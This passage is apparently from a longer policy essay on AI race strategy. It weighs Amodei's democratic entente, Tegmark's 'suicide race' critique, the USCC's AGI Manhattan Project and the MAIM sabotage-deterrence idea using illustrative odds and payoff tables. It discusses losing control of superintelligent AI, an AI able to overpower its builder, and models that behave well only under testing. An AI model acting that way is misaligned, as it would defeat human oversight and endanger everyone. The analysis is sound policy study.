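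### A world with one AI power or two

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. Amodei disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He judged that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower costs roughly followed the industry's usual trend.

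He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. He thought smugglers could hide a trade of that size but would struggle to hide one worth $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

Amodei writes that American companies would "definitely" have the millions of chips, so the open question was whether China would too. If it did, the world would be bipolar. Even with equal AI, he expects that China could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses, and that its industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, "at least temporarily", with only the United States and its allies having such AI.

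Amodei doesn't say how long this temporary lead would last, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He guesses that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Suppose powerful AI first takes a million chips, and China has 50,000. Costs must then fall twentyfold before China can match it, which takes a little over two years. If China has 250,000 chips, costs must fall only fourfold, which takes a year. Some of the savings come from better chips, which the controls would keep out of China, so the delay could be longer. It could also be shorter, because a Chinese company could make up for having fewer chips by training for longer.

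When the year or two is over, China has the AI that America had at the start. The United States is still ahead if it has used the time to improve its own AI. Amodei thinks a temporary lead might become durable in this way, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. But he had written in a footnote to the October essay that this feedback would probably occur but matter less than people imagine, because physical experiments, data and institutions would limit what more intelligence can achieve. Weaker feedback would make it easier for China to catch up. The essays are consistent, since in January he claimed only that a durable lead was possible, but the footnote is a reason not to rate that possibility very highly.

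### What the hedges cover

Amodei calls the entente his "current guess" at the best approach. He hedges almost every later step as well:

| Outcome | October 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies gain an advantage | "even just a temporary one" | "at least temporarily", if China lacks the chips |
| The advantage lasts | "may be able to parlay" it into a durable one | "unclear", but "at least the possibility" |
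| Democracies lead the world in the long run | "could optimistically lead to" this | "might take" a long-lasting lead |
| AI favors democracy inside countries | "may", with "a good chance" of a gradual shift | – |
| Liberal democracy and stability triumph | "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" | – |

He calls the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival. He says it would be very difficult to achieve and would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance threats and rewards.

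Only the last row of the table uses wording close to the official scale for probability words, on which "not likely" would suggest odds below 55%. But that row covers both relations between countries and politics within them. If each independently has a 70% chance of going well, the chance that both do is 49%. Amodei could therefore think that the democracies will probably come out ahead internationally and still write "perhaps not even likely".

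The whole essay also describes a world in which everything goes right, and near the end he writes that he doesn't know whether such a world is realistic. Its hopeful passages therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast.

### Why rivals might join

The strategy works if each new member makes holding out less attractive for everyone else. Suppose a rival government values winning the AI contest at 100, joining the coalition at 30 and losing at 0. It will hold out as long as it believes its chance of winning is above 30%. Then other countries join, and the rival loses suppliers, customers and research partners. If that lowers the value of both winning and losing by 10, the rival will keep holding out only if it believes its chance is above 40%. A government that puts its chance at 35% would refuse at first and join later, even if its AI had not fallen further behind. In practice its chance would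 fall too, because the new members' engineers and factories would be working for the coalition.

The same logic can keep the coalition from growing. The first countries to join give up their other options before they know whether the coalition will win, and they have to trust the United States. The magazine Current Affairs criticizes Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies as simplistic, and points to recent American military actions against other countries. Governments that share this view will want more in return for joining.

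A bigger difficulty is that an autocracy's leaders may not want what the coalition offers. Amodei wants the coalition to promote democracy, and hopes it could provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, including AI that coaches dissidents in undermining a dictator. Chinese citizens might value membership at 30, but a leadership that expects to lose power as a result might value it at 5, and would then hold out if its chance of winning were above 5%. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal is more attractive to China's leaders in this respect because it includes a promise not to interfere in the country's affairs.

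Amodei also slightly weakened China's incentive to cooperate in January 2025, when he wrote that everyone should be able to benefit from AI and that the aim was only to keep authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance. China has less reason to make concessions for new medicines if it would get them anyway. He could reconcile the two positions by sharing medicines freely and reserving chips or the most capable models for members of the entente.

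### Why a shorter lead could be enough

A coalition has to stay ahead only until enough countries have joined, while a country that relies on force has to stay ahead until its new weapons are deployed. Once enough countries have joined, their combined markets, factories and control over chip equipment put pressure on the rival even if its AI catches up. The coalition still needs some military superiority, or the rival could threaten its members one by one, but it doesn't have to be able to win a war outright.

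Suppose that the democracies have an 80% chance of a lead of at least six months but only a 20% chance of a lead of at least two years. If force requires a two-year lead and bargaining requires a six-month lead, bargaining is more likely to succeed whenever rivals are more than 25% likely to accept a deal. If they are 50% likely to accept, bargaining succeeds 40% of the time, compared with at most 20% for force.

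Six months is very little time for diplomacy, though. Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace in December 1953, but the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of the proposal, was not established until 1957. The benefits of AI would also arrive slowly. Amodei expects them over the five to ten years after powerful AI appears, and guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries in that time. During a lead of a year or two, the coalition could offer mostly promises. It therefore has to recruit most of its members before it has the AI, perhaps by offering them chips, which it can deliver immediately.

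Atoms for Peace also shows the risk of sharing technology. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. The coalition could reduce this risk by letting members use its AI over the internet while keeping the model weights private, but some of the AI's abilities would still spread through distillation.

### The odds his words imply

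The percentages here are a reader's inferences. "Definitely" suggests a chance of at least 95% that American companies have the chips. Amodei thinks that with strict enforcement the United States "may be able to" keep China from getting millions of them, which might mean a chance of 50–75%. Together, these estimates give the democracies a 50–70% chance of a temporary advantage.

Amodei is much less sure that the advantage would last. A reader might take his "unclear" and "at least the possibility" to mean a 20–50% chance. If the chance of keeping control of the AI is 80–90%, the odds of a lasting advantage are about 8–32%. Amodei thinks only well-enforced controls would keep China from getting the chips. If China has only a 10–20% chance of failing to get them without such controls, the odds drop to about 2–9%.

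For bargaining to make the advantage last, enough countries must join the coalition, rivals must fail to cancel the lead by theft or sabotage, and the main adversaries must eventually accept the coalition's offer. A 50% chance of all three requires a probability of about 79% for each, and a 20% chance requires about 58%. China's acceptance seems the least likely to reach either figure, because of what the offer would mean for its leaders.

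Odds of 8–32% could still justify the strategy. Amodei sees some value in even a temporary advantage because he thinks parity could favor China. The case is weaker if a failed attempt leaves the democracies worse off, for example by convincing China that it has to race.

### The suicide race

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is fundamentally flawed and against American national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He thinks the race to AGI is a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects both sides to lose massively if either one builds AGI, because nobody knows how to control it.

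He argues that most alignment work trains a model not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He also challenges the companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He thinks companies that claim to have a secret plan are lying, because a company that lost the race would be far better off if the winner could control its AI. That is a good argument against keeping such a plan secret. But we can't infer how likely failure is from the lack of a convincing plan, since a company might keep control through several imperfect safeguards or luck.

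If Tegmark is right about control, meeting the other conditions can't make a decisive lead likely. With a 5% chance of keeping control, even a democracy certain to be first, far ahead and safe from sabotage has only a 5% chance of a decisive lead.

It does not quite follow that racing is a mistake, because China might build the same uncontrollable AI if the United States abstains. Suppose an American victory is worth 100, a world where both countries abstain 60, a Chinese victory 0 and loss of control −100. Assume also that the United States wins if it races, and that both countries have the same chance of keeping control. The decision then depends on how likely China is to race after the United States has stopped:

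| Chance of keeping control | Racing is better if China's chance of racing anyway is |
|---|---|
| 80% | above zero |
| 50% | above about 55% |
| 5% | above about 97% |

At 5%, even certainty that China will race barely strengthens the case for the entente, since racing is then worth −90 and abstaining −95. Haste probably makes control harder, and if it does, racing is worth less than the table shows.

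Tegmark thinks China would stop too. He expects each government to ban uncontrollable AI at home, even without a treaty, once it understands that such AI would take away its power. Both could still develop what he calls "tool AI", meaning systems that their developers have shown they can control. Such bans are plausible if leaders agree that control is very unlikely. If they put the chance of control at 50%, or disagree about it, some may prefer the gamble to letting the other side win, and either country could ban dangerous products in public while its military works on AGI in secret. So unless the chance of control is tiny, his claim that the entente is a mistake whatever one's geopolitical preferences is too strong.

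### What Amodei could reply

Amodei doesn't discuss loss of control where he sets out the entente. Elsewhere in the essay he briefly notes that an unaligned AI would bring the discussion back to risks. To him, the basic development of AI seems inevitable because market forces drive it, but the risks are "not predetermined" and people can greatly change them. If so, abstaining from building AI would mostly change who builds it, and the sensible response to a low chance of control is to raise that chance.

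In another post, Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that considers superintelligence inevitable and concludes that its own side had better build it. His complaint applies to Amodei only in part, because Amodei has since proposed ways for governments to hold AI back. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for outside testing of the most powerful models, including for loss of control, and for government authority to block or reverse their deployment. These measures would help most with dangers that testers can detect before release, and less if a company loses control of a model it is still using internally or if a model behaves well only during testing.

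Amodei and Tegmark mainly disagree about the last factor in the chain, the chance of keeping control. The entente strategy aims to make the lead long enough and use it before rivals can cancel it. Tegmark could accept all of that reasoning and still reject the plan. Amodei doesn't estimate the chance of keeping control in either essay, so his case for the entente is incomplete on the point that matters most to Tegmark.

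Testing would also use up some of the lead, as Aschenbrenner's safety pause would. If Chinese developers don't wait, a six-month delay could ruin a plan that needs two years of superiority for a military victory. The entente could survive the same delay if most of its members had already joined.

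## The US–China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to fund a race to AGI. Unlike Aschenbrenner and Amodei, it did not explain what the United States should do with its lead after winning.

Congress created the Commission in October 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for American national security. For its 2024 report, the Commission heard 59 expert witnesses at six public hearings and received classified briefings. All 12 members voted to approve the report. The AGI program is the first of the report's 32 recommendations.

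### What the Commission asked for

The program would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission recommends that Congress let government agencies sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and that it provide the funding. It also recommends that the secretary of defense give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels in a system that puts defense orders ahead of commercial ones. Suppliers must fill DX orders before lower-rated or unrated ones.

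These powers would help a company that can't get enough chips or electrical equipment. But the recommendation has no budget, deadline or managing agency. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in early 2025 that the Commission had more or less left the contract details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also relied on contracts with industry. His version is much looser than the merger of labs that Aschenbrenner predicted.

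The Commission's goal is also unclear, because its definition blurs AGI and superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by developing it first. Racing to acquire AGI does little to help spread it. Being first matters most if the Commission means superintelligence.

### An American lead in most of AI

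The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for its argument that the race was necessary. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, he writes that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections that recommend racing to build it. The Commission therefore doesn't estimate when AGI will arrive, who will build it first or what an AGI lead would be worth.

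In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), USCC writes that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor". It is more cautious about AI, writing only that leadership "has the potential to reshape the global balance of power". Either outcome would fall well short of dominating every rival.

One of the chapter's main findings is that the two countries are "neck-and-neck" across AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries taken together. China is well ahead in batteries. In AI, the Commission considers the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power, cloud services and models, and thinks each country has some advantages in data.

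The details also favor the United States. The Commission cites an estimate that Chinese companies are about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Huawei claims that its Ascend 910B chip performs up to 80% as well as Nvidia's A100 in training language models, but the A100 came out in 2020, and many of the chips China makes with its older equipment are defective. China has spent heavily to catch up, perhaps $197.5 billion on semiconductors since 2014. It also planned to increase the country's total computing power by about 50% between 2023 and 2025. That is slow compared with the threefold yearly growth Aschenbrenner estimated for the best models' training runs, though his estimate is for individual training runs, not a country's total computing power.

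The Commission comes closest to a forecast when it judges that China, on its own, is "not likely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips" with current technology. On the ICD 203 scale, that wording suggests the chance of China catching up is below 55%, and probably below 45%. The Commission adds that military and intelligence uses probably need only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market needs, so a chip shortage might not hold the Chinese military back much.

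### The factors the Commission leaves out

The chapter gives good reason to think that an American company would probably be first even without a government project. If the project raised that chance from 80% to 95%, and the other factors in the chain were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, as in the original example, the odds of a decisive lead would rise from 14% to just under 17%.

A well-funded project could also make the lead longer. If it raises the chance of a long enough lead from 0.5 to 0.7, the odds rise to 23%. But if the project also makes China more determined to steal or sabotage the work, and the chance of using the lead in time falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the odds fall to 14%. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that kind of reaction, but the Commission doesn't mention it in its recommendation.

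In a comment that Lovely reprints, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two. He imagines that Xi Jinping sees the American AGI, declares a national emergency and starts a crash program. The Americans could hack the Chinese project, seek a UN ban on rival AGIs and enforce it with air strikes, sell China a license, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern thinks the US can't just rely on the AGIs to come up with a plan, because they may find only plans that the government has already refused to carry out. The United States was in a similar position in the late 1940s, when it had the atomic bomb but no acceptable way to stop the Soviet Union from building one.

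The recommendation also lacks a plan for keeping control of the AI. When Axios asked about this, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" and that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government did. That is a good reason to prefer an American AGI if someone can control it, but it is irrelevant to whether control is possible.

With three of the four factors missing, the Commission's words barely limit the odds of a decisive lead. A reader might infer a 75–90% chance that the United States reaches AGI first. The chance of a decisive lead can't be higher than that, but it could be only a few percent. The Commission could still make the same recommendation at those odds if it thought that falling behind China would be bad enough.

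### Whether China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then advising the chief executive of the software company Palantir, gave Reuters a simpler reason for the project: "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Lovely objects that nothing in the Commission's report supports this. The report shows that China wants to lead the world in AI, but China could want that for better factories, surveillance and weapons without planning to build AGI.

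Lovely asked Helberg for comment and got no reply. Lovely doesn't claim that China isn't racing, but he points out that the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan targeted a trillion-yuan AI industry by 2030, which is not much more than market analysts expect and far less than AGI might produce. The plan predates ChatGPT by years, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Gwern adds the impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had met Chinese officials, investors and researchers. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, and a quiet confidence that China could let the Americans go first and catch up a few years later.

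Lovely also lists technical mistakes, such as the Commission's references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These mistakes suggest that the commissioners or their staff didn't know the field well, though the Commission could still be right about China.

Kuiken's account suggests that the Commission didn't have better evidence that it couldn't publish, although it sometimes puts what it learns from briefings in a classified annex. He told Axios that he had asked his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, said he would worry more about the United States being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead" than about too little regulation. This is an argument for precaution, which doesn't depend on China probably racing.

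Whether the precaution makes sense depends on how China would respond. Suppose there is a 10% chance that China is racing, and that if it races, it would beat an unprepared United States 60% of the time and a prepared one 20% of the time. The United States then has a 6% chance of losing without the project and a 2% chance with it, provided that China's plans stay the same. But if the project makes China more than 30% likely to race, the United States is more likely to lose than if it had done nothing. If the chance that China is already racing is instead 40%, the risk of losing is 24% without the project, and the project would reduce it to 20% even if it made a Chinese race certain. Kuiken's argument for precaution therefore still needs evidence about what China is doing, which Lovely says is missing.

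Later evidence is mixed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) said the race was "already on". It cited Chinese infrastructure investments of about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power, and suggested they could be seen as a first move toward a national superintelligence strategy. But China might build the same data centers for ordinary commercial AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If this is right, Helberg's claim was premature in 2024, but China could still change course.

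### The argument of *The Manhattan Trap*

Even if China is racing, it may be a mistake to race against it. Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of Oxford, accept the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument and try to show that they count against it. There are two:

- Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, military power has to jump quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. The jump also has to be large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence.
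- States are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would do. A state that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions, one of which is war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenseless, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited conventional strike. The United States could avoid this risk if China didn't understand the threat, but then China wouldn't be racing. The United States could also try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centers required would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because China would have more reason to attack if it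 couldn't keep up by stealing the research.

Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that an AI able to defeat every military in the world would also be able to defeat the state that built it. The rapid progress that would make a lead decisive also leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and competition encourages developers to spend less of that time on safety.

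The remaining danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled the AI, whether a company, an official or part of the military, would have the same advantage over other Americans as the country had over China, which would make a coup much easier. This danger reduces the value of a decisive lead, which is W in the break-even rule, but not the odds that the United States gets one.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will. Their illustration uses these payoffs:

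| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

(In the original table, the numbers give a trust dilemma only if the second country's payoff comes first in each pair.)

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to do the same. Inspections would then work even if far from perfect, because neither side would want to cheat unless it believed the other was cheating. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project by its huge data centers, with help from whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into the chips.

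### Where a defender of the race can resist

The payoffs are the weakest part of the argument. Someone who thinks the United States would probably keep control, and that China wouldn't dare attack a nuclear power, might value an unopposed American victory at 12, above the 10 for mutual restraint. The United States would then race whatever China did. Even a smaller change to the payoffs makes cooperation much harder. If racing against a country that holds back is worth 9 and a race between both is worth 4, each side has to be more than 80% confident that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

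Katzke and Futerman can reply that the three dangers make such high values unreasonable, but they don't estimate how likely loss of control or war is. They show that the dangers are greater if superintelligence is decisive, which is useful because advocates of a race often discuss the advantage without the dangers. This doesn't establish that the dangers are great enough to make racing a mistake.

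They give their own example in which racing is the rational choice. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China builds superintelligence, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control. A state that cares only about its own survival would take the 10% risk. It would abstain only if a treaty reduced China's chance to below 10%, or if racing added a risk of about 11% or more of an equally bad war. Neither condition is far-fetched, but whether either holds is an empirical question.

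A defender could also question how well China would know when to attack. Satellites can show where a data center is, but not how close the AI inside is to superintelligence. If the jump in power is as sudden as the first assumption requires, China may have very little warning. This could prevent an attack, or it could lead China to attack earlier rather than risk waiting too long. Rendall and colleagues think the uncertainty is dangerous. They write that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that both sides could go to war believing they have a good chance of winning.

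Many supporters of the Commission would probably prefer to reject the first assumption and argue that AGI is worth having for ordinary economic and military reasons, even if it never defeats nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If so, China would have less reason to attack. This reply avoids much of the trap, but it also weakens the case for a Manhattan Project, since the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without a crash program. The risk of war also depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

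Verification may be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from most civilian AI, but Harris and Harris report that American companies believe they are about to build superintelligence. A treaty might therefore have to restrict the same data centers that run commercial products. Katzke and Futerman also concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a project harder to detect.

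The trap argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner, who states both assumptions openly. It is weaker against the Commission, which never says whether it expects AGI to be decisive. If it does, it should tell Congress how to address the risks of war and loss of control, and if it doesn't, it has not explained why AGI needs a wartime program.

### What a secure project would need

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year studying how the government could run such a project and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading labs. They favor preparing for one, but warn that until the labs are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose", because China would get any breakthrough too.

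They describe how the United States could fail at even the first step of the chain, reaching superintelligence before China. In their scenario, an American lab gets close, and China notices and steals what it needs. Chinese agents then sabotage the lab in ways that look like accidents, while Chinese companies finish building superintelligence. If this is a realistic possibility, the 75–90% chance of the United States getting there first that the Commission's evidence suggests is too high.

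Preventing it would take much more than contracts and priority ratings. Data centers depend on Chinese-made components that could hide surveillance or sabotage devices, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Many researchers at the labs are Chinese nationals, and the Chinese government pressures people with family or financial ties to the country. Harris and Harris want a new data center designed to be secure from the start, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group can use the AI unchecked. They also want the project to work with American intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad, which would make it hard to persuade China that the project was defensive.

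Moving the supply chain to the United States would take years. If it takes four years and AGI is two years away, the government has to choose between a secure project that starts too late and a fast one built with suspect parts. Harris and Harris think the risk can be reduced in the meantime, but only with hard trade-offs. A project meant to raise the chance of being first could therefore make theft and sabotage easier by concentrating the work in one place before it is secure.

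Their evidence has limits, since they rely heavily on anonymous sources and redacted some passages. They say the leading labs are "almost certainly" penetrated, which would mean a probability of at least 95% on the ICD 203 scale. But a spy who can read a lab's internal messages can't necessarily copy its best model at the decisive moment, so the chance that China steals enough to cancel the lead could be much lower.

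### What came of the recommendation

The Commission's later publications focus more on other parts of the competition. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has chapters on China's use of supply chains as a weapon and on its rapid electrification, both of which affect how fast the United States can build data centers. USCC's *Two Loops* (March 2026), a working-group paper, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes a different route to advantage. Chinese companies can use open models, which need less computing power, in factories across the country and collect industrial data that no competitor has. Even successful controls on training chips might not stop this. If the paper is right, China could lead in manufacturing even if an American company reaches AGI first. The Commission's next annual report is due in November 2026 if it keeps to its usual schedule.

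The Trump administration adopted the proposal's goal of winning but mostly not its method. As Rendall and colleagues note, the administration has promised to win by removing regulations. This leaves the race to private companies. The Genesis Mission also invokes the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to apply AI to science rather than to build AGI. The Defense Department's contracts with AI companies resemble the contracting the proposal calls for, but on a much smaller scale.

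In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in which the companies promised to police themselves (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and doesn't resemble the Commission's proposal. If it works, it could improve the odds of keeping control of AI, which the proposal ignored, but it does nothing to speed up American development.

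In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). The force could become the managing body that the 2024 recommendation lacked, and an intelligence chief is a natural choice to lead it if its main job is to protect the labs. But it would also need money, long-term contracts and an order to build AGI to become the Manhattan Project that the Commission called for.

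## Mutual assured AI malfunction: why a bid for dominance would be stopped

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks and colleagues use the Commission's Manhattan Project as their main example of a plan that would fail because China would stop it. They argue that no powerful state would wait quietly while a rival built superintelligence, and that wrecking such a project is fairly easy. If every government knows this, none will dare to try openly. They named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

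### A threat whether or not the builder keeps control

According to the argument, China has a reason to stop an American superintelligence project whether or not it expects the United States to keep control of the AI. With superintelligence under its control, the United States could invent weapons far faster than China could, while an uncontrolled AI would threaten China along with everyone else. American promises would do little to reassure China. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the original paper's critics, point out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

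A rival has more to fear from a strategic monopoly than from subnuclear dominance, which would leave its nuclear deterrent working. Hendrycks and Khoja mention better missile defenses, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons, but they think any single weapon matters less than the ability to keep developing new ones faster than anyone else. A rival can therefore worry about losing its deterrent without knowing which invention would defeat it.

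The argument also requires AI projects to be vulnerable. Training the best models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most labs have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. If covert sabotage, cyberattacks and strikes on data centers all failed, a rival could turn to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

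*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. States do sabotage weapons programs they fear, but none of these targets could have retaliated with a nuclear strike on the American mainland, as China could.

### The strategies they reject

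Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence after rejecting three alternatives. A hands-off strategy would let companies develop and release whatever they like, which does nothing about terrorists or loss of control. A moratorium would halt development, perhaps once tests found a dangerous ability such as hacking. They object that militaries want those abilities, and that without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A monopoly strategy, such as the Commission's, depends on rivals accepting permanent inferiority, or a risk of extinction, when they could still prevent it.

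MAIM resembles a moratorium more than this suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep each other from starting a full-speed intelligence recursion, which amounts to a ban on one kind of AI research, enforced by threats of sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in 2023. Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. MAIM differs mainly in that it can begin without a treaty, though each side still has to find out what the other is doing.

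### What they say about the odds

Hendrycks and colleagues give no probability that a bid for dominance would succeed. But the tenfold speedup they describe would make even a lead of a few months valuable, so an unopposed bid looks more likely to succeed.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats loss of control as the default result of a full-speed recursion and calls it "highly likely". If that means 80–95%, the builder has only a 5–20% chance of keeping control, so the odds of a decisive American lead could be no higher than 20%, even if nobody interfered.

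Superintelligence Strategy warns that officials might come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI, and contrasts this with a much stricter limit from the Manhattan Project. Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders, reportedly thought the work should stop if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded about three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher. Physicists could calculate the danger to the atmosphere, whereas nobody can yet calculate the danger of losing control of an AI. But Compton's figure was a limit on the risk he would accept, and the difficulty of measuring a risk doesn't justify a looser limit.

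### The rival's decision

A rival should sabotage a project if the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of the attack and of whatever the attack provokes:

s × [p(success)·D + p(catastrophe)·X] > K + p(escalation)·E

p(success) is the chance that an unopposed bid gives its builder a decisive lead, and D is how much the rival would lose as a result. X is how much the rival would lose in a catastrophe, such as loss of control, and s is the share of this expected harm that sabotage would prevent. The rival weighs the prevented harm against K, the direct cost of the attack, and E, the harm of a war.

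Suppose China thinks that an unopposed American bid has a 30% chance of success and a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that either would cost it 100 units. Its expected loss is 50. Suppose also that a war would cost it 150. It considers two kinds of attack, with these invented numbers:

| | Cyberattacks | Missile strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm prevented | 20% | 60% |
| Harm prevented | 10 | 30 |
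| Direct cost | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of war | 2% | 20% |
| Total expected cost | 4 | 32 |

China would carry out the cyberattacks but not the missile strikes. If sabotage lowers the American chance of success by the same proportion as it lowers the harm, cyberattacks would cut that chance from 30% to 24%, and missile strikes would cut it to 12%. An American government that values the standoff at 20 and victory at 100, and ignores the risk of catastrophe, would go ahead despite the cyberattacks. It would give up only if it expected missile strikes, and on these numbers it has no reason to expect them.

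But the decision about missiles is close. If China put the American chance of success at 35% instead of 30%, strikes would prevent 33 units of harm and cause 32. No intelligence agency could estimate that chance to within five points, so an error too small to notice could decide whether China attacks.

A smaller threat wouldn't justify missile strikes. If China expects only subnuclear dominance and values that loss at 40, strikes aren't worthwhile even if the bid has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of catastrophe, though cyberattacks still are. Physical attacks are therefore much more credible against a bid for a strategic monopoly.

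MAIM works only if rivals think an unopposed bid for dominance is dangerous enough to stop, and the builder thinks an opposed bid is too unlikely to succeed to be worth continuing. A bid can be dangerous even if it is unlikely to succeed. For example, if an American bid had only a 3% chance of success but a 60% chance of catastrophe, missile strikes would prevent about 38 units of harm, enough to justify them. Hendrycks and colleagues can therefore expect sabotage even if they think the United States would probably not have achieved dominance without it.

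### Whether sabotage would do more than delay a project

Critics doubt that a state would see its bid for dominance as hopeless just because rivals opposed it. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make the state regret succeeding. MAIM begins with denial. But developers monitor a model's training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if somebody tampers with it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. He notes that he has seen only a limited number of games, but in those, sabotage slowed both sides' progress without stopping it.

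If denial only delays a project, rivals may have to threaten punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), raises another difficulty. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, it argues that a state that halts its own program loses essentially what it would lose in an attack. If so, this is the case in the break-even rule where a failed race does no extra harm, so any chance of winning justifies the attempt.

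The RAND argument is overstated when applied to a mutual slowdown. A state that accepts a slowdown keeps its data centers and its ordinary AI industry, and its rival slows down too. It may lose all of this if it waits to be attacked. The argument is stronger if a government expects its rival to cheat, because it would then be giving up its project and getting nothing in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend money and time protecting its data centers, which would slow its research. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would know what it intended. Threats aimed specifically at intelligence recursion might persuade it to choose a less dangerous method. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a policy, but it weakens the claim that no state will dare to bid for dominance. A six-month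 delay would also leave most of a two-year lead intact, as with Aschenbrenner's safety pause.

### Whether rivals would see a bid coming

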